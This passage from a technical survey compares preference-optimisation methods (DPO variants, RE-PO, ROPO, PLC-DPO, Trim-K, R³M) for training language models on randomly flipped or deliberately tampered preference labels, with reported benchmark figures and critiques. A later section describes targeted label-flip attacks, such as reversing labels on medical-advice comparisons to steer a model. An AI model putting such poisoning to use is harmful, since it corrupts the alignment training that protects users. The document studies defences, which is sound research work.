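A smaller β′ reduces the influence of doubtful pairs further, and a very large one gives back DPO. At the default of 1, the loss is −log(average of σ(m)), which is lowest where the average sigmoid loss is lowest. On a full dataset, Dr. DPO therefore has the same best model as the sigmoid version of SymPO, with the same protection against random flips. (In practice the average covers one batch, which changes the size of the updates.)

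Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with up to 40% of the labels flipped at random. Without added flips, Dr. DPO ranked 66.2% of test pairs correctly and DPO 63.6%. At 40% flips, the figures were 58.8% and 55.2%, so Dr. DPO's lead grew only from 2.6 to 3.6 points. The gap at 40% was larger when GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers. Dr. DPO won 61.7% of those comparisons and DPO 49.0%. But Dr. DPO had won only 56.7% without added flips, and it is hard to see why flipping labels should improve its answers. Lowering DPO's β helped when the starting model had learned from poor text, but did not make up for flipped labels.

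A true worst-case rule suits a different problem, the one addressed in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), where preferences differ between regions and groups and change over time. The loss alone cannot show whether a pair has a high loss because it comes from an underrepresented group, in which case it may deserve more weight, or because someone clicked the wrong button, in which case it deserves less.

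### DPO-PRO and confident margins

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do use a worst case, but only for the labels. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft label q, the estimated probability that people prefer A to B. It comes from several votes, repeated queries to a language model or the scores of a reward model. For each pair, DPO-PRO replaces q with the probability p that makes the loss largest, subject to

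(p − q)² ≤ ρ × q(1 − q),

where ρ sets how far p may move. If the model ranks A higher, the loss grows when p falls, and if it ranks B higher, the loss grows when p rises. The order that the model ranks lower therefore gains weight, up to a limit.

Reversing a label raises the DPO loss by exactly the margin, so the worst case has a simple form. With m as the margin of A over B and L as the DPO loss,

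DPO-PRO loss = q L(m) + (1 − q) L(−m) + c|m|.

The coefficient c is √(ρq(1 − q)), or less where needed to keep p between 0 and 1. The added term penalises a large margin in either direction, most strongly when opinion is almost evenly split. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the method as a penalty on overconfidence. The next table shows where the loss is lowest when ρ = 0.1.

| Share preferring A | Margin, DPO on soft labels | Margin, DPO-PRO |
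|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

When the majority is below about 65%, the penalty outweighs the votes and the margin stays at zero. With a single yes-or-no label, q is 1 or 0, so the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO is ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest softening such labels slightly if developers want protection in this case too, but the penalty is then equally strong for every pair.

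Random label flips move q towards one half, which shrinks DPO's margin, and DPO-PRO shrinks the margin further. If 90% of people prefer A and the flip rate is 30%, q falls from 90% to 66%. DPO's margin then drops from 2.20 to 0.66, and DPO-PRO's drops from 1.42 to 0.04.

In their main test, Kim and colleagues trained the small language model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, with soft labels from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They mixed each label with its reverse at rates of 30% and 60%, then used the same reward model to compare the trained model's answers with the preferred responses. The DPO-PRO column shows the best result from three values of ρ at each noise level.

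| Flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 32.6 |
| 30% | 28.2 | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| 60% | 21.8 | 21.4 | 24.1 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO performs best on this measure at every noise level, but it comes last at 30% noise. Its lead at 60% is only weak evidence of robustness, because most labels are wrong at that level and a method does better by learning less from them.

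In a second test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme that must decide whom to call. The soft labels came from a language model that judged each training pair ten times. Without flipped labels, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons with the reward functions in the training data, and DPO won 55.0%. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%. Kim and colleagues do not explain why DPO-PRO gained so much from worse labels.

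### RE-PO and the probability that a label is correct

Unlike these two methods, *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether each recorded label matches the annotator's error-free preference. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between guessing hidden facts, in this case whether the labels match, and updating a model.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded order, which for DPO is σ(m), and let η be the annotator's reliability, the share of their labels that are correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this label is correct is

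w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

With a reliability of 0.8 and a model probability of 0.1, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Training then splits the pair between the two orders:

loss = −w log σ(m) − (1 − w) log σ(−m).

The pair's weight under this loss is w − p, which is 0.21 here, compared with 0.90 under DPO. When training starts, p is one half for every pair and w equals η, so the loss is the same as cDPO's with a flip rate of 1 − η.

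For any reliability η above one half, w is larger than p, so an update still moves the model towards the recorded order, though only weakly when w is low. Cao and colleagues' claim that a low w flips the direction of training is therefore not quite right. The difference w − p equals the weight that the pair would have under the exact likelihood loss with a flip rate of 1 − η. RE-PO's addition is to learn the reliability during training.

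It sets each annotator's reliability η to the average posterior w of their labels. In practice, it moves the old η a tenth of the way towards the average for the current batch. Suppose an annotator with η = 0.8 has four labels in a batch, and the model gives those labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The values of w are 0.97, 0.97, 0.80 and 0.31, which average 0.76, so the new η is 0.796.

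Cao and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the true reliability if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences. In their tests on a small Qwen model with synthetic noise and one or two annotators, the estimated reliabilities stayed close to the share of labels that matched GPT-4o's.

The main experiment used UltraFeedback prompts, added no label flips and treated all labels as coming from one annotator. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison that corrects for length, adding RE-PO to DPO raised the win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 28.5% to 35.5% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 40.8% to 44.1%. RE-PO also improved on the standard versions of IPO, SimPO and CPO (another variant of DPO) for both models, though simple label smoothing did better in two of these six cases.

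The 7-point gain on Mistral depends heavily on the settings. It came with a starting reliability of 0.9, while starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave between 30.9% and 31.4%. The result was 30.9% when the reliability hardly changed, moving only a thousandth of the distance at each batch. The rest of the gain may come from learning the reliability or from choosing the best of several noisy results.

In one example, the prompt asked only for a category number. The preferred response gave the right number but continued with a series of invented problems, while the rejected response gave the number and one short explanation. RE-PO estimated the probability that this label was correct at 0.037. At a reliability of 0.9, this means the model assigned the recorded preference a probability of about 0.004.

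### Discarding pairs: ROPO

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, combine a more tolerant loss with a filter. The loss is a weighted sum of DPO's logistic loss and the sigmoid loss. At the recommended setting it is about

0.25 × logistic loss + 3.48 × sigmoid loss.

A pair has a weight of 1.00 at a margin of 0, 0.59 at −2 and 0.31 at −4. Unlike the weight under a pure sigmoid loss, this weight never falls below about 0.25 when the margin is negative, so a correctly labelled but difficult pair can still influence training. Liang and colleagues also keep the logistic part because it leaves some probability for minority preferences.

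ROPO alternates training with filtering. After each round of training, it drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To keep the prompts from those pairs, it has the model write new responses to them. It then pairs each new response with one of the original two, labels the original as better and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. These new labels are guesses, and they will be wrong whenever the new response is better than the original.

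How accurately a filter finds flipped labels depends on the loss it uses. On Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs that ROPO would drop had flipped labels, compared with 34% of the pairs with the highest DPO loss. If a fifth of all labels were flipped, dropping a fifth of the pairs with 60% precision would lower the flip rate among the remaining pairs to 10%, but it would also remove a tenth of the correctly labelled pairs.

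Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets with 0%, 20% and 40% of the preference labels flipped at random. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, Mistral's win rate on UltraFeedback fell from 91.1% to 87.7% with ROPO and from 90.6% to 82.7% with DPO. On the summarization data, it fell from 79.0% to 75.8% with ROPO and from 63.0% to 49.6% with DPO. Label errors already in the summarization data probably don't explain all of ROPO's 16-point lead without added flips, since ROPO also trains on fresh responses that DPO doesn't use.

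The experiment with parts removed supports this reading. These are win rates for Mistral on UltraFeedback:

| Version | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With the filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With the filter and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the loss adds 3.7 points and the filter 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call the filter the most effective part of ROPO. The new responses help most when no labels are flipped. In tests by Nishimori and colleagues with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ROPO beat DPO at 40% flips by 1.6 points on HH-RLHF and 2.9 on UltraFeedback.

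### Reversing labels and neutralising ties

*PLC-DPO* adds a third possibility to correct and flipped labels, a pair with no clear preference. It converts each margin into a standard score z, using running estimates of the mean and standard deviation, and gives the three states the scores

- clean: z/τ₁ plus a constant,
- flipped: −z/τ₁ plus a constant,
- tie: −|z|/τ₂ plus a constant.

The temperatures τ₁ and τ₂ set how quickly the evidence changes the scores. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives each pair three shares. The clean share weights the DPO loss, the flipped share weights the loss for the reversed label, and the tie share weights a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. With equal constants and both temperatures at 1, a pair at z = −2 is 96% flipped, 2% clean and 2% tie. Training begins with plain DPO and then mixes in the correction, more strongly for pairs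 where one share dominates.

Subtracting the mean can make a pair count as mostly flipped even though the model agrees with its label. If the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a z of −1.5 and counts as 91% flipped. Unless the margins are very skewed, around half of all pairs have a negative z even in a dataset without errors. The gradual start and the mixing with DPO limit the harm.

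The main comparison measured how often three models trained on UltraFeedback without added flips beat DPO. The table gives their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent, where 50 means no difference from DPO.

| Model | Dr. DPO | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 47.1 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 57.7 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 47.5 | 48.8 | 60.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47.3 | 42.6 | 58.9 | 61.4 |

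Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO averaged 60.5% and the next-best method 55.5%. It sometimes lost to DPO, scoring 42.5% on one benchmark with the smallest model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the 7-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO shrank to a quarter of a point. Dr. DPO and RE-PO had beaten DPO in their inventors' own tests but mostly did not here, so their gains seem to depend on the model and settings.

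Luo and colleagues criticise PLC-DPO for giving every pair some share of the reverse loss, so that no label counts fully as given. Their method, RW-DPO, also divides margins by a typical spread but does not subtract the mean, so a negative score always means that the model disagrees with the label. Each pair has a reliability between 0 and 1. A penalty keeps it at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. Beyond that threshold, the reliability falls as the contradiction grows, and it can reach exactly 0, where the method treats the label as reversed.

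In fine-tuning tests with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose. It matched the win rate of the strongest recent method and exceeded that of DPO trained on the original labels. Undoing the artificial flips could at best recover the original labels, so either RW-DPO also corrected errors already in them or its reweighting helps for another reason.

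FA-DPO, the method of *When Human Preferences Flip*, uses a logistic regression to predict each pair's flip rate from its features. If we use these rates in the exact likelihood loss, a pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.60 when its predicted flip rate is 5% and 0.12 when it is 30%. Luo and colleagues note that the method finds the right answer only if the regression is correct. We may not be able to tell from the labels alone whether it is, just as we cannot determine a single flip rate from them.

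*CompassDPO* (2026) introduced Winsorized DPO (wDPO) in March 2026 under an earlier title. Winsorizing replaces the most extreme values in a sample with less extreme ones instead of deleting them. The revised paper argues that earlier methods overlook how unreliable comparisons distort the training of a whole batch, and it uses the margin as a guide to keep safety training stable.

### When a model checks its own training labels

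Training can treat a rare but valid preference like a wrong label, as with the terse proof in the KTO example. If most of a dataset favours detailed answers, correctly labelled pairs for the few prompts that call for a one-word answer end up with a negative margin. The table shows what happens to such a pair when its margin is −2.

| Treatment | Weight towards the recorded order |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 |
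| RE-PO, reliability 0.8 | 0.23 |
| Dropping the pair | 0 |
| Full reversal | −0.12 |

With RE-PO, the rare pairs keep pushing the model in the right direction, so it may learn them late. If a filter drops them, they can no longer correct the model. Reversing their labels makes the margin more negative, which strengthens the apparent evidence that the original labels were wrong. The reversed labels push the model only slightly, because it already ranks the pairs in that order, and most of the harm comes from losing the original push of 0.88.

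When labelling errors are systematic, relying on the model to identify them can give a worse result than making no correction. In the earlier example about length, 55% of people prefer the shorter answer, but one-sided errors reduce its share of the recorded labels to 44%. At a reliability of 0.8, RE-PO learns a preference of (0.44 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 40% for the shorter answer. Plain DPO would have learned 44%, which is closer to the true 55%.

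Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to treat wrong labels as correct. They saw no sign of this and note that their starting models already had good preferences. With a DPO loss, though, those preferences do not affect the first posterior probability that a label is correct, because all margins relative to the reference model start at zero. Later estimates depend on what the model has learned from training on those same labels.

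Luo and colleagues describe a related ambiguity. Their loss stays the same if one reverses every label and replaces each reliability w with 1 − w, so an opposite solution fits the data equally well. An initial round of DPO selects the solution that treats most labels as correct, and the consistency proof assumes that this first fit points in the right direction. The proof also needs margins that grow with the size of the dataset, as does their result on finding every flipped label.

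*PLC-DPO* reports that its assignments remained stable in checks for self-confirmation. This suggests that errors did not run away, but the assignments could also be stable if the model consistently mistook one kind of valid preference for noise. A more direct test would add a known minority of valid exceptions to the training data and measure how often each method drops or reverses them.

### Evidence from outside the training labels

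A small trusted set, with labels that careful people have checked, can reveal errors that can't be detected from the training data alone. With 400 trusted pairs, the standard error of a percentage near one half is 2.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish the true 55% preference for shorter answers from the recorded 44%. Meta-learned weighting, a technique from image classification, uses such a set during training. A training pair gains weight if an update on it would also lower the loss on the trusted pairs, and loses weight if the update would raise that loss. This can restore weight to a pair with a negative margin, as long as the trusted set contains similar pairs. If one-word answers suit 1% of prompts, 400 random pairs will include only about four examples.

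A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. In collaborative methods such as co-teaching, two models train together, and each selects the low-loss pairs that the other learns from. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 10% of the valid pairs. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the valid pairs are rejected by both models, but if their mistakes coincide, 10% are. Two models trained on the same biased labels are likely to share the bias. A separately trained reward model is more independent, but Liang and colleagues object that it adds cost, can be wrong in specialised fields and has proved ineffective at filtering out randomly flipped labels.

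If the data records who gave each label, a method can use many labels to estimate each annotator's reliability. Suppose the model gives the recorded order of a pair a probability of 0.1. The probability that the label is correct is 0.68 if the annotator's reliability is 0.95, but only 0.12 if it is 0.55. Knowing that an annotator is reliable can therefore keep a method from discounting an unusual judgement, as it would if it used the margin alone.

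Cao and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 identified people. Compared with DPO, RE-PO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. They did not run RE-PO on the same data with one shared reliability, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing who gave each label. RE-PO estimated a reliability close to 1 for most annotators and a much lower one for a smaller group. Some of that group may have been careless and others may have had different tastes, but RE-PO cannot distinguish the two. If an annotator disagrees with the model so often that their estimated reliability falls below one half, RE-PO counts their labels in reverse.

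## Guarantees against deliberately corrupted labels

A person who tampers with preference labels can choose which ones to change, so the errors may not average out as random flips do. Suppose 150 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons concern medical advice, and an attacker reverses the labels on 100 of those 150. Only 1% of all labels have changed, but two thirds of the labels on medical advice are now wrong. rDPO assumes a single flip rate for the whole dataset, and with ε = 0.01 it hardly differs from DPO. The guarantee for symmetric losses fails because it requires every pair's flip rate to be below one half. A larger dataset doesn't help if the attacker controls the same share of it.

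### A limit in place of a flip rate

Guarantees against tampering assume a limit on how many labels can change, instead of a flip rate. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) models an attacker who inspects all the comparisons and then sets the labels of at most a fraction α of them arbitrarily. A guarantee must hold for every choice the attacker could make within that limit, so it also covers honest mistakes, however they are distributed, as long as they affect at most a fraction α of the labels.

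The limit α has to come from knowledge of how the data were collected. For example, if no annotator supplies more than 2% of the labels, α = 0.02 covers any one dishonest annotator. For corrupted rankings, the limit also has a ceiling, since *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) proves that reliable estimation becomes impossible once about half the samples are corrupt.

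### Corruption-robust rewards and the role of coverage

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, whose first version appeared in 2024, let the attacker alter the responses as well as the labels. Their general approach has three steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the share 1 − α of the comparisons that it finds most probable, alternating between choosing those comparisons and refitting.
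2. Collect all the rewards that explain the data almost as well.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these rewards, with a reinforcement learning method that itself tolerates corrupted data.

The first step resembles ROPO's filter. It keeps a tampered label only if that label is at least as likely under the fitted model as the labels it removes.

The remaining damage depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons span the ways responses can differ. If only 2% of the pairs differ in politeness, an attacker who controls 1% of the labels can reverse half the evidence about politeness, and one who controls 2% can reverse all of it. This is why the error bound of Mandal and colleagues divides the corrupted share, α, by a measure of coverage. If the data cover every direction well, the loss of reward grows almost in proportion to α. Under two weaker conditions,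 it grows with √α or with the fourth root of α. Halving the bound therefore requires cutting α to about a half, a quarter or a sixteenth of its value, respectively.

For attacks on labels alone, Zhou and colleagues prove bounds proportional to α with full coverage and to √α without it. The second bound also applies to rDPO, and part of it remains no matter how much data is collected. Coverage matters more for DPO than for reinforcement learning with a cautious choice of policy, as in the third step above. The bound for DPO needs data on every policy the model could represent, while this kind of reinforcement learning needs data only on how a good policy differs from the reference model.

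Correcting for random flips can increase the effect of tampering. Zhou and colleagues consider a developer who flips labels at random to protect annotators' privacy. If an attacker changes labels after these flips, the correction multiplies the attack's term in the bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, that factor is about 1.67. If the attacker changes labels before the flips, the flips reduce the attack's effect and the correction restores it to its original size.

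Like the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, these bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so they are a poor guide to the absolute size of the error. According to Zhou and colleagues, the 2024 proof by Mandal and colleagues omitted this factor by mistake. The 2026 revision has an exponential factor in its bound for full coverage.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats tampered labels as rare outliers. Its method, R³M, adds a separate shift to each comparison's margin, with a penalty of λ per unit of shift. The best shift caps a pair's DPO weight at λ. With λ = 0.3, a flipped pair at a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.98 under standard DPO.

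The R³M paper proves that the reward estimate converges if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. But at the penalty weight used in the theorem, any nonzero shift increases the penalty more than it reduces the loss, so every shift is zero and the estimate is ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore doesn't show that R³M is more robust than standard training.

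One of the robot experiments uses deliberately chosen errors, reversing the labels of the pairs with the clearest difference in reward. On a simulated running robot, ordinary training reached 84% of the return available with the true reward when 12.5% of the labels were reversed, and 9% when 25% were. R³M reached 87% and 21%, so its cap helped but did not prevent the collapse at 25%.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several agents with different preferences. The aim is to find an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. The error again grows almost in proportion to the corrupted share of the data if coverage is full, and with the square root of that share if the data cover only an equilibrium and deviations from it by single agents.

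### Trim-K: removing the pairs with the most influence

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents Trim-K, a method that removes the K pairs that could do the most harm if their labels were false, without trying to find which labels were tampered with.

The guarantees assume a log-linear model, which describes each response by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and learns one parameter per feature. Let v be the features of the preferred response minus those of the dispreferred one. DPO's gradient pushes the parameters along v with strength β × (1 − σ(m)), where m is the margin. If the label is flipped, the gradient pushes the opposite way with strength β × σ(m). The two strengths add up to β, so a flip shifts the pair's gradient by βv, whatever the current parameters are.

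The size of this shift, β times the length of v, is the pair's impact score. Reversing the label changes the sign of v but not its length, so the score is the same whether the label is true or false. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute every pair's score before training.
2. Sort the pairs by score and remove the K highest.
3. Train with ordinary DPO on the rest.

A variant, Soft-Trim-K, keeps all the pairs but gives the pair at rank j, for j up to K, a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − j)/τ). A small τ brings the variant close to full removal, and a large τ brings it close to plain DPO.

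Compared with DPO on the full, clean data, Trim-K's gradient has two sources of error. Removing pairs introduces a bias, even if nobody has tampered with the data. Tampered pairs that remain after trimming add an error of at most Kδ/(N − K), where N is the number of pairs and δ is the highest score among those kept.

Suppose the preferred response in each of ten pairs has more of a single feature. Two pairs have a score of 2 and eight have a score of 0.5. With β = 1 and all margins at zero, each pair pulls the parameter up by half its score. The table shows the average pull for K = 2, with τ = 2 for the soft version.

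| Flipped labels | DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The two high-score pairs | 0 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Two low-score pairs | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.22 |

Flipping the two high-score pairs stops DPO from learning anything at the start, but doesn't affect Trim-K, which has already dropped them. If the attacker flips two low-score pairs instead, DPO's error is only 0.10, while Trim-K's is 0.275, with 0.15 from the lost data and 0.125 from the flipped pairs it keeps. Trimming therefore lowers the worst-case error here from 0.40 to 0.275, but makes the milder attack more harmful.

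The general formula cannot show even that improvement. Flipping K labels can shift undefended DPO's average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. Yang and colleagues' bound for Trim-K adds two terms to the same sum, so it is never lower than DPO's. In the example, the bound is 0.625 for Trim-K and 0.40 for DPO. Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee does not rank methods.

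To bound the error in the trained model, they divide the gradient error by the curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data determine the parameters. Curvature is low where coverage is poor. The argument also requires training to stay within a bounded region. With 384 features, as in their main experiment, the curvature is at most about 0.0026. A gradient error of 0.1 would then allow a KL divergence of over 700 from the clean model, but no measured divergence exceeded 1.1. A quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference parameters raises the curvature but adds some bias.

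### What trimming achieved

Yang and colleagues' main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit. They trained only a log-linear layer on top of a small frozen language model. They flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test and not an estimate of real tampering. They chose the flips at random, by highest impact score, or to steer the model towards a particular wrong policy. The table gives the KL divergence from DPO trained on clean data, over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Zero means no difference. For rDPO, ε was 0.3 in the three columns with flips and 0 in the first, where the method is ordinary DPO.

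| Method | No flips | Random | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

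Trim-K does best against an attack that flips exactly the pairs Trim-K removes. The remaining gap of 0.018 is due to the lost data. Under the targeted attack, only 42% of the flipped pairs had scores among the K highest. Trim-K therefore removed about 20,000 flipped pairs and 28,000 clean ones, which lowered the share of wrong labels only from 30% to 25%. It ended up further from the clean model than DPO did.

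The penalty accounts for most of the protection against the targeted attack. It reduces DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowers it to 0.118. Trimming's gain is small but real, since removing the same number of pairs at random did worse in all ten trials. WDPO, a method designed for preferences that shift between groups, did better still. Its divergence is about 0.1 in every column, with or without flipped labels, so part of its stability may come from responding less to labels in general.

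rDPO is the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack. The extra weight that it gives every label, 0.75 at ε = 0.3, is justified only if the wrong labels are scattered at random. Dr. DPO's extra weight on labels that the model agrees with backfires once the model has learned from the tampered ones.

Smaller experiments repeated the targeted attack on three datasets, with 6,000 training pairs each. The divergences below cover only the two responses in each test pair, so they cannot be compared with those above.

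| Dataset and share flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP, 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

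Trimming alone did not improve on DPO in any row. With 5% of labels flipped, the penalty moved the model further from the clean result than the attack did, so a developer who expected little tampering would have done better here with no defence.

### The cost of a wrong K

The guarantee applies only if K is at least the true number of flips, but setting K too high makes training lose clean data needlessly. On the full SHP data with no flips, setting K to 30% of the pairs produced a divergence of 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K.

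Yang and colleagues also fixed a targeted attack at 20% of the labels and varied K from 0 to 32%. Without the penalty, a higher K generally did more harm. On HH-RLHF, the divergence rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 at 32%. With the penalty, K made little difference, and the divergence stayed between 0.063 and 0.064.

Choosing K by validation did not reveal the size of the attack. The best K for Trim-K was zero in eight of nine runs without the penalty, and 32% in eight of nine runs with it. The selection also relied on a model trained on clean labels, which a developer facing real tampering would not have.

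### From log-linear models to language models

Flipping a label no longer shifts the gradient by a constant amount when training changes the features themselves. In a full language model, a flip shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. That difference changes as the model learns, so a pair with little influence at the start may have a lot later. The loss is also no longer convex, so a bound on the gradient error no longer gives a bound on the distance between models.

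Yang and colleagues also tried a small nonlinear network with 272 parameters on top of frozen features. When a targeted attack flipped 30% of the labels, the average divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence for Trim-K with the penalty to 0.106. The pattern matches the log-linear results, but results from a network this small are weak evidence about a model with billions of parameters, where each score requires a gradient as large as the model.

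The other guarantees have similar limits. Mandal and colleagues assume rewards that are linear in known features and report only grid-world simulations. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and R³M's win rate was about 4 points higher than DPO's on both dialogue and summaries. But those results used the original labels, and further tests on the same tasks corrupted labels only by flipping them at random.

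## Which method helps under which conditions

Nearly all the comparisons between these methods come from papers that introduced one of them, so a result deserves more trust when it favours a method other than the paper's own. The table lists the method the evidence favours in each situation.

| Condition | Method favoured | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few wrong labels | DPO, or a robust method that reduces to it | Moderate |
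| Random flips, about 10% | rDPO or the exact likelihood (UDPO), by a small margin | Moderate |
| Random flips, 20% to 40% | rDPO, UDPO, PLC-DPO or RW-DPO | Moderate; the reason for the gains is unclear for the last two |
| Errors that depend on the text | No general-purpose loss | Weak |
| Near-ties | PLC-DPO | Weak; one paper, by its inventors |
| Single ratings or very uneven classes | KTO or another single-response loss | Good for usability, weak for noise |
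| Responses sampled from the model itself | DPO or SimPO ahead of KTO | Moderate |

### When the labels are mostly right

Robust methods lose little accuracy on clean data if they reduce to DPO there. Luo and colleagues compared methods in a simulation with a known linear preference, tuning each one on clean validation labels. They measured error as the distance between the estimated and true parameters, divided by the true parameters' length. With no flipped labels, the error was 16% for DPO, 18% for their own RW-DPO, 25% for PLC-DPO, 31% for the exact likelihood and 45% for rDPO.

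When no labels were flipped, the exact likelihood and rDPO did badly because they had to assume a positive flip rate ε, and so corrected for errors that weren't there. With ε = 0, both are ordinary DPO. When 10% of the labels were flipped, rDPO's error was 22% and DPO's was 36%.

Filtering can reduce performance far more. *PLC-DPO* trained Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar-60k, a dataset with comparatively clean labels, and compared each method with DPO trained on the same data. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three benchmarks.

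| Method | No added flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 46.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 |
| RE-PO | 46.0 | 49.4 | 55.1 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 |

ROPO loses three in four comparisons on the original labels but wins more than two in three when 30% of the labels are flipped. It drops a fixed share of the pairs, so when few labels are wrong, most of the pairs it drops are correctly labeled. This may not fully explain the losses, since ROPO also trains on new responses with guessed labels, and it beat DPO 59.6% of the time on UltraFeedback without added flips.

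Label smoothing also tends to make results slightly worse. In the same paper, cDPO won about 46% of comparisons with DPO on each of three models trained on the original UltraFeedback labels.

### When flips are random

The most useful recent test is by Luo and colleagues, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with three runs per setting. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, ran PLC-DPO at its published settings and chose RW-DPO's main setting using validation data. They then used a reward model to compare each model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO for two passes on unflipped labels, so a score of 50% means the two models did equally well.

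| Method | One pass, no flips | One pass, 30% | Two passes, no flips | Two passes, 10% | Two passes, 20% | Two passes, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.8 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | same as DPO | 25.7 | same as DPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | same as DPO | 26.8 | same as DPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 48.5 | 32.6 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 48.8 | 31.6 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

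After two passes, rDPO's lead over DPO grows from 3.5 points at 10% flips to 5.5 at 30%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* found the same pattern with larger gaps. Because both papers promote a competitor of rDPO, its growing lead over DPO is the best-supported finding on random flips. cDPO did not beat DPO under flips in either paper.

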